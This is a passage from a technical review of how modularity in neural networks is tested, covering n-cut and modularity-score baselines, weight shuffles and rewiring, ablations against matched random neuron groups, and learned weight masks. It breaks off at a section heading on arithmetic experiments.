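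Islands probably also explain the strangest figures in the table. With L1 and pruning, the shuffled networks averaged 2.72 while the trained ones averaged 10.06. An L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many small ones. In a trained network, the large weights have to line up so that signals can pass from one layer to the next. Shuffling scatters them, which can leave pairs of neurons joined by one large weight and little else. The trained networks then fail the test because the shuffled ones contain many islands, so the failure is poor evidence that the trained networks lack modules.

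The same effect could also produce a false pass. Among the small convolutional networks, only those trained with an L2 penalty passed reliably, and only before pruning. On MNIST, their average n-cut was 2.2 lower than that of their shuffles. Each group in the shuffled networks contributed about 0.85, so two or three islands in the trained networks would be enough to account for the difference. Filan and colleagues warn that L1 and L2 penalties sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks". Reporting each group's size and contribution to the n-cut would show whether islands caused the pass.

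### What a weight shuffle leaves unexplained

Shuffling a layer's weights in a pruned network moves the zeros, which changes which neurons are connected, and also rearranges the non-zero weights among the connections. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the earlier version of Filan and colleagues' study, separates these effects with a topology-preserving shuffle, which rearranges only the non-zero weights so that the same pairs of neurons stay connected.

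The trained, pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks chosen as examples each had a lower n-cut than their topology-preserving shuffles, which had lower n-cuts than the full shuffles. Both the pattern of surviving connections and the placement of weights on them therefore contributed to clusterability. The pattern of connections contributed much more when the networks had trained with dropout.

The earlier version used four groups and 320 shuffles, and it included a less favourable result that the later version left out. Of 10 fully connected networks trained without dropout on shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images, only 1 had a lower n-cut (meaning it was more clusterable) than all of its shuffles, and 5 had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, 9 of 10 had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. Accuracy was about 42% in both cases.

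Filan and colleagues also tested whether the structure that beats the shuffles is related to learning. They trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. The networks' n-cuts stayed within the range of untrained networks, and after pruning none of the 20 networks beat all of its shuffles. When the researchers cut the data to 3,000 images, networks without dropout could memorise the labels, and each of the 10 beat all of its shuffles. Clusterability therefore seems to accompany learning, even when networks only memorise random labels.

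In the earlier version, after 1,000 passes through the unlearnable images, 4 of 20 pruned networks each still had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, although none had learned anything. If training had left the weights in random positions, each network would have had a 1 in 321 chance of scoring lower than all its shuffles.

One possible cause is that a weight shuffle does not preserve each neuron's total weight. In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black in every image. They never send a signal, so the training error cannot adjust their weights, while weights from other pixels grow or shrink. A shuffle evens out these differences, which have nothing to do with modules. Unused pixels cannot fully explain clusterability, since every pixel varied in the random images that networks memorised. But neurons' total weights can differ for many other reasons, and ruling them all out requires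 a baseline that preserves those totals.

The result also depends on the number of groups. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all of the pruned fully connected networks that Filan and colleagues tested had lower n-cuts than their 320 shuffles. None of the 40 networks did with two groups, where the trained networks had n-cuts of 0.31 to 0.33 and their shuffles had almost the same.

The likely reason is that the best way to split a layered network in two is to separate the early layers from the late ones. A network with six layers of neurons has five sets of weights between them. If each set has the same total weight, a cut through the middle set leaves two sets on each side, and the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Shuffling weights within layers does not change this figure. If the algorithm chooses that cut in both the trained and the shuffled networks, the test cannot detect modules that run through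 the layers.

### Why a positive Q is not a test

The modularity score Q has a random expectation built in, unlike the n-cut. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write it as

Q = Σᵢ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²]

where eᵢ is the weight inside group i, dᵢ is the sum of its nodes' total weights, and m is the weight of the whole network. The squared term is the share expected inside the group at random. In the eight-neuron example, each module has e = 12 and d = 32, and m = 32, so Q = 2 × [12/32 − (32/64)²] = 0.25. This agrees with the n-cut about which split is best, because all groups of four neurons have the same total weight.

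The best partition of a random network also has a positive Q, so a positive value is not evidence of modules by itself. Guimerà and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the best Q in a random graph where every pair of S nodes has probability p of a link:

Q_max ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3)

For a random graph of 200 nodes with a 2% chance of each link, the formula gives a Q_max of 0.54. In large graphs, Q_max depends almost entirely on pS, the average number of links per node. Sparser random graphs have higher scores, so pruning a network can raise its Q without creating modules. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* extends the calculation to random graphs whose nodes have unequal numbers of links, and offers it as only "a first clue" to significance.

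A network can also score high without random fluctuations. Guimerà and colleagues show that a plain ring of S nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, has a maximum Q of 1 − 2/√S. For 200 nodes that is 0.86, even though all parts of the ring are alike. Q is high because cutting the ring into arcs leaves most links inside an arc, and far fewer would be inside one under the formula's baseline, where each node can link to nodes anywhere on the ring.

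Q also tends to rise with network size. Good and colleagues showed that the maximum Q approaches 1 as more modules of a fixed size are added, at least in sparse unweighted networks. They therefore warn against comparing Q between networks of different sizes, since a larger model may have a higher Q only because of its size.

A high Q therefore needs the same test as a low n-cut, with the search for a partition repeated on every randomised network. A partition that passes this test may still not be the right one.

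Good and colleagues show that many other partitions can score almost as well as the best one. Suppose a network has 20 well-separated modules of equal size. Merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to combine the 20 modules into larger groups, and up to about 52 trillion if every module has links to every other. Not all of these groupings score well, but many score close to the best partition.

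The best-scoring partition is sometimes wrong. Take 24 groups of five nodes, each fully linked internally, and join the groups in a ring with single links. Keeping the 24 groups separate gives Q = 0.8674, while merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.8712. Merging scores higher because random wiring would put less than one link, on average, between two groups, so a single link counts as more than chance.

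The problem also affects real networks. In the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, Good and colleagues found many high-scoring partitions whose largest modules differed. Merging all but the nine largest groups in each partition reduced the average difference between partitions by only 0.05%. They expect other scores to behave similarly, which would include the n-cut. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable in the ImageNet networks, and raised the number of random starts for k-means from 10 to 100. More starts help the algorithm find a better score, but researchers also need to compare the partitions from different runs before calling any group a module.

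### An expectation that respects layers

The standard Q assigns some expected weight even to pairs of neurons that cannot connect, which are most of the pairs in a layered network. If all the weights within each layer of the six-layer network from the n-cut example are identical, the network has no modules. Separating the first three layers from the last three still keeps four fifths of the weight inside groups, while the expected share is only half. Q is therefore 0.30, entirely because of the order of the layers.

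*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applied the Louvain algorithm, a fast search for partitions with high Q, to small networks trained to move through grid worlds. The resulting groups spanned too few layers to follow a computation from input to output.

For two layers, the solution is to expect weight only between nodes that can be connected. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) does this for graphs with two kinds of nodes, where links run only between different kinds. If node i on one side has total weight kᵢ and node j on the other has total weight dⱼ, the expected weight between them is kᵢdⱼ/m, where m is the total weight of all links. The expected weight between two nodes on the same side is zero.

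In the eight-neuron example, each neuron has a total weight of 8, and m is 32. The standard formula gives an expected weight of 8 × 8/64 = 1 between every pair, including A1 and A2. Barber's formula gives an expected weight of 2 between each A and each B, and 0 between two As or two Bs. The table compares the resulting scores.

| Split | Standard Q | Barber's Q |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed split | 0.25 | 0.25 |
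| Two neurons from each layer, with a claimed pair broken up | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three from one layer and one from the other, with two strong partners | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| The same, with one strong partner | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| All the As against all the Bs | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Splits with two neurons from each layer score the same under either formula. The others score higher under Barber's formula, because it does not penalise a group for containing neurons from the same layer. *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* (2021) warns that keeping this penalty wastes computation and can produce misleading partitions.

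A deeper network needs a separate expectation for each set of weights. The expected weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is the total weight leaving the first multiplied by the total weight entering the second, divided by the total weight between the two layers. All other pairs have an expected weight of zero. A hidden neuron thus has one total for incoming weight and another for outgoing weight. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes a similar method for directed graphs, in which each node has two copies, one as a source of links and one as a target. With this expectation, the six-layer network of identical weights has a Q of zero for every partition.

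The correction improves the search, but the baseline is still necessary because an algorithm can find a positive layer-aware Q in random weights. Shuffling and reclustering can give a valid p-value even with the standard Q, because the shuffled networks have the same layers. With the standard Q, however, the algorithm may use its groups to separate layers, as it probably did when Filan and colleagues asked for two groups.

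*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* uses an algorithm that leaves out the input neurons at first, then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The scores are isolation, the share of a group's weight that stays inside it, and agreement with groups based on correlated activations. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% on average. But the algorithm only makes mergers that raise their sum, so the gains do not show that the groups are real. Testing that would require running the entire procedure, including the mergers, on shuffled networks.

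A division is harder to test in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their residual connections carry each layer's output forward to all later layers. Two neurons can therefore affect each other strongly even if their layers are far apart and no single weight connects them. Multiplying the output weights of one neuron by the input weights of the other measures their connection, but then many more pairs of layers can interact, and each pair needs its own expected weight. Filan and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left other domains open.

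### Baselines that keep each neuron's connections

Degree-preserving rewiring, unlike a weight shuffle, preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. It repeatedly picks two connections, say from a to b and from c to d, and replaces them with connections from a to d and from c to b. After many swaps, little else about the original wiring should remain. In a pruned artificial network, both connections in a swap have to come from the same weight matrix, so that the layers stay intact.

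Swapping connections does not work in a fully connected network, because every allowed connection already exists. Researchers have to preserve each neuron's total weight instead. The usual method treats a weight of 5 as five links and rewires them separately. If the weights are not whole numbers, it first multiplies them all by a large constant. Silva, Kojaku and colleagues (2025) found in *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* that the p-value depends on this constant. Making the constant 100 times larger reduces the spread of the baseline scores about tenfold, and with a large enough constant almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

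The scale of a neural network's weights is arbitrary, so this method would give an arbitrary p-value. Silva and colleagues avoid the problem by first randomising the connections, then drawing each connection's weight from a distribution whose spread is proportional to its mean. Shuffling the weights also avoids the problem, because it reuses the actual weights, and multiplying all of them by the same number changes neither Q nor the n-cut.

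Studies of connectomes (maps of the connections in a brain) show how much these choices can matter. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a simulated network, wired like a fruit fly's visual system, to detect the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, its error was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a randomly wired network of the same size. Its average activity was also lower, at 0.656 compared with 1.861.

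However, both networks had started from parameters already trained on the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random parameters, the difference in error disappeared and the difference in activity fell from 1.21 to 0.03. Replacing the random wiring with degree-preserving rewiring removed the remaining difference in activity, and the rewired network was slightly less active than the fly's. The unfair starting point therefore accounted for about 97% of the activity difference, and the weak baseline accounted for the rest.

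The degree-preserving comparison is less strict than it sounds. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two thirds of the connections stayed in place. A baseline that keeps most of the original wiring may hide a real effect of that wiring. The result on error is safer because it also held against the fully random network. All the comparisons cover only the first 5 or 10 steps of training.

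In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) used human connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a linear readout on the activity. Earlier studies had found that such networks do better than degree-preserving rewirings of themselves, and had attributed this to the wiring. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues pointed out that rewiring a weighted network also reassigns its weights, so the comparison mixes the effect of the wiring with the effect of how the weights are assigned.

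To separate them, Bertamini and colleagues kept the real wiring and reassigned its weights by the same rule that the baseline used. Let s be the real network's score, s̄ the average score after this reassignment, and μ and σ the average and standard deviation of the rewired networks. Then

(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ

The first term on the right is the effect of the wiring, and the second is the effect of weight placement. The average s̄ needs many draws because a single reassignment can shift the result by about one standard deviation, which is as large as the effect.

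Across 200 adult connectomes, the real networks scored 0.98 standard deviations above their rewirings on average. Wiring accounted for 0.70 standard deviations of this and weight placement for 0.28. With two other baselines, which assign weights differently, weight placement accounted for 56% and 75% of the advantage. The wiring effect was small but remained positive with all three. In 524 newborns it was larger, at 2.28 standard deviations with the ordinary degree-preserving baseline, but artificial graphs with many local clusters and a few long-range links did at least as well. So the advantage is real but not specific to brains. It also depends on how the researchers fit the readout, shrinking sharply when they penalised large readout weights.

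Filan and colleagues' two shuffles allow the same separation in a pruned artificial network. The gap between full shuffles and topology-preserving shuffles measures the effect of which connections survive pruning. The gap between topology-preserving shuffles and the trained network measures the effect of where the weights are placed among those connections. Comparing the trained network only with full shuffles measures both effects together.

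Some networks are more modular than even a strict baseline. Therianos found that the fruit fly larva's connectome had a best Q of 0.499, compared with 0.090 for a typical rewired version, and all 1,000 rewired versions scored lower than the original. This effect is much larger than any reduction in n-cut among the ImageNet networks, and the number of connections per neuron cannot explain it.

Yet the same connectome shows that a high Q is little help in deciding where one module ends and another begins. Therianos compared groups found by clustering with the regions anatomists had labelled. For the lateral horn, clustering gave 201 neurons and the anatomical labels gave 445, with 164 in common. For the central complex, which is involved in navigation, clustering gave 77 neurons and the labels gave 34, with only 10 in common. Therianos considers only the mushroom body sharply bounded, and states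 which boundary each later result about the other two regions depends on.

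## Testing whether groups of neurons do separate work

Filan points out in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024) that clusters in the weights help people understand a network if they perform different sub-tasks, but that their relevance is otherwise unclear. Hod and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons in image classifiers perform different sub-tasks by comparing each group with random groups of the same size from the same layer.

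### From clusters to matched random groups

Hod and colleagues turned each network into a graph in two ways. The first uses absolute weights, as in the n-cut tests. The second links two neurons by the squared Spearman correlation of their activations across a set of images. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it picks up any consistently rising or falling relationship, even a curved one. The researchers recorded activations before the ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero, hiding how strongly an image suppressed a neuron. Both methods discard the signs of the weights or correlations.

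They then ran spectral clustering, either on the whole network or on each layer together with its neighbours. This gave four partitions of every network, with 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They split each cluster by layer because layers at different depths represent different things. In this section, a "group" is the part of a cluster that lies in one layer.

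For each group, they drew 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer. They skipped groups of one neuron and groups that filled a whole layer.

Matching by layer matters because ablation does more damage in some layers than in others. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the language model GPT-2, four of them in the first two layers. Ablating five random heads from anywhere in the model lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.029 on average, but ablating random heads from the same layers as the candidates lowered it by 0.051. Ablating the candidates lowered it by 0.412, far more than either baseline, but a weaker effect might have exceeded only the first.

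The random groups should also be allowed to overlap with the real one. Suppose only one neuron in a layer of 256 matters, and the layer is randomly partitioned into groups of 16. A given group has a 1 in 16 chance of containing the critical neuron. If it does, about 1 in 16 random groups drawn from the whole layer will contain it too, and the p-value will be around 0.06. If the draws come only from neurons outside the group, none of them can contain it, and 1,000 draws will give a p-value of 0.001. An arbitrary group would then reach 0.001 about 6% of the time. Huang excluded the candidates from the layer-matched draws, but also compared them with draws from all 144 heads, and the candidates again beat all 1,000 random draws.

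### Measuring importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues started from an idealised modular network in which each sub-task is necessary for good performance, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and no group performs more than one. They measured importance because removing any group from such a network would hurt performance, and coherence because the neurons in a group would respond to the same features of the input.

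To measure a group's importance, they set all weights into and out of it to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on test images not used in the clustering. Accuracy is a coarse measure when a network is nearly always right, because removing a group can make the network less confident without changing its answers. Their MNIST networks scored between 97.6% and 99.4%. Huang had the same problem with GPT-2, which scored 99.5% on a copying task, and therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer instead.

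One of their three measures of coherence is the class range, which is the largest drop in accuracy on any class when a group is removed, minus the smallest. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on cats, 2 on ships and something in between on every other class, its class range is 28. A high range suggests that the group helps to recognise particular classes. The range also depends on the group's importance, since a group whose removal changes nothing has a range of zero.

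The visualisation score is the highest total activation an optimiser reaches for the group by adjusting an image's pixels. If one image can strongly excite the whole group, the neurons probably detect related features. However, the total adds up absolute values from before the ReLU, so strongly suppressing a neuron raises the score as much as strongly exciting it.

To measure output entropy, Hod and colleagues fed the same image to the network and calculated how uncertain its classification was. Low entropy suggests that the group is associated with one class or a few.

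### Combining the ranks into a Fisher statistic

Each group now has a rank from 1 to 20 among itself and its 19 random groups, where 1 is the most important or most coherent. Hod and colleagues converted rank r into a centred percentile, p = (r − 0.5)/20, which runs from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05. They combined the percentiles of a network's n groups into the Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

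A group in first place contributes −ln 0.025, or 3.69. A group in last place contributes only 0.03.

If the clustering has nothing to do with function, all 20 ranks are equally likely, so the expected value of F is the average contribution over the ranks:

−(1/20) Σᵣ ln[(2r − 1)/40] = ln 40 − (1/20) ln(1 × 3 × 5 × … × 39) = 3.689 − 2.706 = 0.983

This is the null value of 0.98 that Hod and colleagues give. With unlimited random groups, p could take any value between 0 and 1, and the expected null value would be exactly 1.

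The p-value for a network comes from a chi-square distribution. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, it falls below e^(−t/2) with probability e^(−t/2), so −2 ln p exceeds t with the same probability. This is the tail of a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom add across n independent terms, so 2nF can be compared with a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For 80 groups, F has to exceed about 1.19 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Using only 20 ranks makes the test slightly conservative, because it lowers the average contribution from 1 to 0.98 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.92.

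For the smaller architectures, Hod and colleagues trained five networks and averaged their p-values. The average of five uniform numbers has a known distribution, which gives a combined p-value of (5m)⁵/120 for an average m of up to 0.2. An average of 0.1 gives 0.0003. If one network has a p-value of 1 and the other four are close to zero, the combined value is still only 1/120, or about 0.008, so a significant result does not mean that all five networks had low p-values. After correcting for the number of tests, Hod and colleagues counted results as significant if p was 0.025 or lower.

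The number of random groups also limits how strong the evidence for any single group can be. With 19 random groups, a tested group's p-value cannot be below 0.05, and about four of 80 tested groups will rank first by chance. The Fisher statistic can show that a network has more high-ranking groups than expected by chance, but identifying which groups account for the excess would take many more random groups.

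### Why the ranks may not be independent

Groups in the same layer do not share neurons. If one contains the layer's critical neuron, the others cannot, so a high rank for one tends to go with lower ranks for the rest. F therefore varies less than it would under the chi-square distribution, which makes the test more conservative.

Between layers, the dependence probably runs the other way. Suppose a critical neuron sends most of its output to one neuron in the next layer. Clustering by weights tends to put both in the same cluster, and splitting that cluster by layer then produces two groups that rank high for the same reason. Overlapping sub-functions caused this problem when Zhang and colleagues tested random groups in T5.

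Even a small correlation matters. With 80 groups and an average correlation of 0.05 between their contributions, the variance of F is about five times what independence implies. For VGG-16, where F was 2.54 for importance, the result would still be nearly 7 standard deviations above the null value. For ResNet-18, where F was 1.42, it would be about 1.9. (The reported p-values imply roughly 80 groups in each network.)

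Researchers can account for dependence within layers by randomly reassigning each layer's neurons to groups of the same sizes, computing F for each random partition, and comparing these values with the F of the real partition. This does not reproduce the dependence between layers. Separately trained networks are independent of one another, so agreement among them is safer evidence than a tiny p-value from one network.

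### What the comparison found

The table shows the Fisher statistics for clusters found in the weights of the whole network, with the effect measure in brackets. The effect measure compares real groups with the average random group. Values above 1 favour the real groups, except for output entropy, where values below 1 do. Hod and colleagues did not report ablation results for VGG-19 or visualisation results for ResNet-18.

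| Network and data | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualisation score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 (1.123) | 0.91 (0.701) | 1.32 (1.003) | 0.92 (1.105) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 (0.837) | 0.84 (0.527) | 1.10 (0.998) | 0.93 (1.026) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.682) | 2.12 (0.407) | 1.46 (0.871) | 0.99 (1.124) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.205) | 0.49 (0.790) | 1.72 (1.043) | 1.19 (0.998) |
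| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 (1.061) | 1.03 (1.003) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.926) | 1.13 (0.957) | – | – |

The evidence is strongest for importance. Across all four clustering methods, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was significant in 19 of 20 cases, but the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five, four of which involved VGG-16.

Coherence depended on the measure. The visualisation score was significant in 15 of 20 cases, but the differences from random groups were often small. In the fully connected networks, F was 1.32 with a p-value of 0.001, but the effect measure was 1.003. The largest differences were in the CIFAR-10 networks clustered by activations, where the effect measure reached 1.379, which means a group scored about 2.2 times as high as the average random group. That result is partly circular, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together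 are easy to excite with the same image.

Of the two measures based on classes, class range was significant in only 2 of 20 cases, both in the CIFAR-10 networks, and output entropy in only 4. In VGG-16, F for class range was 0.49, about 5 standard deviations below the null value, assuming the groups are independent. The reported p-value is 1.00 because the test is one-sided, but the low F means that removing one of these groups spread the damage more evenly across the classes than removing a random group did.

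Filan calls the lack of class-specific groups a negative result. If neurons learn high-level features that people can understand, some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others. The test may have missed class-specific groups because it pools all layers. Early layers detect edges and textures that every class needs, so they could hide class-specific groups in later layers. Separate results for each depth would help settle this.

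Clustering neurons by activations did not reliably find more important groups than clustering by weights, even though activations contain information about what the neurons do. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistics for accuracy drop were 2.54 and 2.15 with weights, and 1.89 and 1.66 with activations. The number of clusters did not change the overall result either. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was 1.85 with 8 clusters, 1.63 with 12 and 1.50 with 16.

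### When significance and effect size disagree

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was 1.50, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸. The effect measure was 0.682, which suggests that the typical group was less important than a random one.

For a group with accuracy drop x, whose random groups have an average drop of μ, the effect measure is

2x/(x + μ)

Hod and colleagues averaged this over all groups. For each group, it is 0 if removing the group does no damage, 1 if it does as much damage as removing a random group does on average, and never more than 2, however large the damage. They chose it over the simpler ratio x/μ because μ can be zero.

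Suppose 40% of the groups rank first, each with an accuracy loss six times that of the average random group, and the other 60% rank last with no accuracy loss. The Fisher statistic is then 0.4 × 3.69 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 1.49, because a first place adds much more than a last place. The effect measure is 0.4 × 12/7 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.69. Both values almost exactly match the reported figures. Most groups in this example are less important than a random one, although the average loss over all groups is 2.4 times the random average.

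The neutral value of the effect measure is also usually below 1. Suppose removing a random group has no effect half the time and lowers performance by 2 percentage points the other half, so that μ is 1 point. A random group then scores either 0 or 4/3, and the average is 0.67. An effect measure of 0.682 could therefore be close to the average for random groups. A result above μ raises the score less than a result equally far below μ lowers it, so the more the random groups vary, the lower the neutral value. Using 1 as the baseline therefore biases the test against the claim for importance but in favour of it for output entropy, where low values are supposed to indicate coherence. Reporting the effect measure for random groups, each compared with other random groups, would give readers the right reference point.

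The two measures conflict more sharply for class range in the same networks, where the Fisher statistic is 2.12 and the effect measure is 0.407. A group that ranks first scores at least the random average, so it contributes at least 1 to the effect measure. At most about 41% of groups can therefore have ranked first, and on their own they would bring the Fisher statistic to only 1.50. The rest must come from groups that ranked well despite scoring below the random average. This can happen if a few random groups have a very large class range and most have almost none, or if the ranking breaks ties in favour of the real group. In either case, many of the real groups may have ranked high because they were compared with random groups that had almost no class range.

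A high Fisher statistic with a low effect measure is evidence about at most some of the groups. It does not show that every group is a module, or that the partition as a whole divides the network into important parts. VGG-16 on ImageNet is the better example, because its Fisher statistic and effect measure agree. Its effect measure is 1.205, and removing a group with that value lowers accuracy about 1.5 times as much as removing the average random group.

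### Matching more than size and layer

Clustering might also produce very important and very unimportant groups by sorting neurons according to strength. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with an L2 penalty, which can leave some neurons with very small weights. If the algorithm groups these weak neurons together, removing them will not hurt performance, while removing a group of strong neurons will hurt it a lot. F would then be high and the effect measure low, even if no group had its own sub-task.

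Drawing random groups with similar total weights would test this explanation. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studies small sets of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. It uses a related control, removing the same number of neurons but choosing those with the largest weights. It also measures how many randomly chosen neurons must be removed to do equivalent damage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers had to remove nearly 10% of all neurons at random before accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero. Readers can interpret this effect size without knowing how much the random groups vary.

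Mean activation matters because setting a neuron to zero changes the network more if the neuron is usually very active. Huang also warns that zeroing a component produces activations that never occurred in training, so part of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, selected neurons by how often they were active, which ordinary random draws do not match. For the eight sets of neurons with the largest effects, they added random sets matched on both frequency and mean activation. Six of the eight passed this stricter test.

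Another approach is to match the total amount of activation removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that adds random features one at a time until the vector they contribute is about as long as the one removed in the real ablation. The random set may contain more or fewer features than the real one, but the disturbance is similar in size, so any remaining difference is due to which features were removed.

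Matching can still hide how much a result depends on strength, so it helps to report strong and weak groups separately. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features that respond to one token with controls of similar activation. The effect size is a rank correlation, where 0 means no difference and 1 means the real features always do more damage. The effect was much larger in the strongest quarter of features (0.69 to 0.83) than in the weakest (0.27 to 0.43), but strength does not explain all of it.

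Matching random groups to the real one on gradients changes which claim the comparison tests. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the error roughly estimates the damage from removing that neuron alone. If the groups match on this estimate, the comparison shows whether the real group's neurons matter more together than their separate effects would suggest, which is a useful test of whether they work as a unit. But if the claim is only that clustering collects important neurons, matching on importance removes the effect that the researchers want to measure.

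Each extra property that the random groups must match reduces the number of suitable groups. A layer of 64 channels may contain few other sets of ten channels with similar weights and activations, so many of the random draws will be nearly the same. Researchers can accept looser matches, but they should report how close the matches are.

### Important and coherent groups without separate jobs

Since importance and coherence are only proxies, the method is best suited to picking out groups that deserve a closer look. It also doesn't show how groups relate to one another. Hod and colleagues did examine some groups directly in a small experiment with networks that added two handwritten digits placed side by side. Nearly all clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and more selectively than random groups did.

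Redundancy can make a group both important and coherent. If several neurons do the same thing, clustering will probably put them together. Removing that group eliminates every copy, while removing a random group leaves some behind. But if two groups perform the same sub-task, removing either one alone may not reduce performance, so both will look unimportant.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that redundancy explains their results. First, clustering by activations should find redundant neurons more easily than clustering by weights, but the groups it found were not reliably more important. This is good evidence against the redundancy explanation, at least for importance. Second, they trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain less redundancy, and reported that these networks often showed more importance and coherence.

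That second comparison is unreliable because the study gives essentially the same figures for these networks in its ablation results as in its visualisation results. Two such different measurements would not agree to three decimal places, so one set is almost certainly a copying error, which Filan's thesis repeats. The repeated figures have standard errors much closer to those of the other visualisation results, so the ablation figures are probably the missing ones. They are needed to show that important groups remain when there is less redundancy.

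The method also does not directly test whether groups do different work. It compares each group only with random groups, so ten groups could all pass because removing any of them harms performance on the same fragile class. A test for separate work would need a table of how much removing each group harms performance on each class. Researchers could subtract each group's average damage and each class's average vulnerability, then check whether what remains is larger than in random partitions. This would be closer to the double dissociation that Saha and colleagues used.

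Whether two neurons belong together also depends on how researchers define similar function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes upstream information, about how neurons respond to inputs, from downstream information, about how they affect outputs. Coherence, as measured by the visualisation score, is upstream and importance is downstream, so a group can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction.

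*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), the workshop version of the study, concludes that image classifiers are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The ablation results support a narrower claim, that some but not all of the groups found by clustering are important and coherent, which is close to how Filan later put it.

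Later work gives little reason to expect that more clearly separated clusters would be more specialised. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found that the clusters in ordinary trained models were heavily entangled, so they trained models with an added penalty on interactions between clusters. The resulting models used smaller circuits but were no more specialised by task. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) found some correspondence between clusters of neurons and the neurons that matter for particular tasks. But neuron importance differed relatively little between trained and random models, which suggests that some of the apparent specialisation is present before training.

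## Testing subnetworks found by masks and circuit searches

Clustering assigns each neuron, with all its weights, to one group, but two functions can use the same neurons through different weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare neurons to wires that carry signals for several computations, and they look for modules among the individual weights. They choose a function and then search for the weights that perform it, whereas researchers who use clustering find groups first and then ask what each one does. The subnetworks for two functions may overlap, so they don't necessarily partition the network.

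### Learning a mask

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that keeps some weights of a frozen network and removes the others. Csordás and colleagues first train a network on its full task and freeze the weights. They then learn a mask for one function, such as addition, using only examples of that function:

1. Give each weight i a number lᵢ, called a logit. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), and it starts at 0.9.
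2. Draw a random mask by Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. For each weight, draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and compute s = σ(lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)). Keep the weight if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(lᵢ).
3. Run the network with the weights that remain, measure the error, and adjust the logits to reduce it. Rounding s to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the method ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustment.
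4. Add a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which pushes every logit down. A weight then survives only if keeping it reduces the error enough.
5. When training ends, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

The masks contain only zeros and ones because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, α. The mask keeps unused weights if α is too small, which makes modules seem to overlap, and removes weights that the function needs if α is too large. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy began to fall, then lowering it slightly.

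### Specialisation, reuse and the inverted mask

Csordás and colleagues test whether a network specialises and whether it reuses modules. A network specialises if it uses different weights for very different functions. It reuses modules if it uses the same weights for a function wherever that function occurs.

One test runs the network with only the weights in a mask. The network should still perform the function that the mask was trained on and fail at the other function. A second test ablates the subnetwork by inverting the mask, which removes those weights and keeps the rest. If only the first function depends on the subnetwork, the network should fail at that function and still perform the other.

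Two further measures describe how much a pair of masks overlap:

IoU = weights in both masks / weights in at least one mask

IoMin = weights in both masks / weights in the smaller mask

IoU stands for "intersection over union" and IoMin for "intersection over minimum". If the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one, IoMin is 1 but IoU is below 1.

### Two experiments with arithmetic

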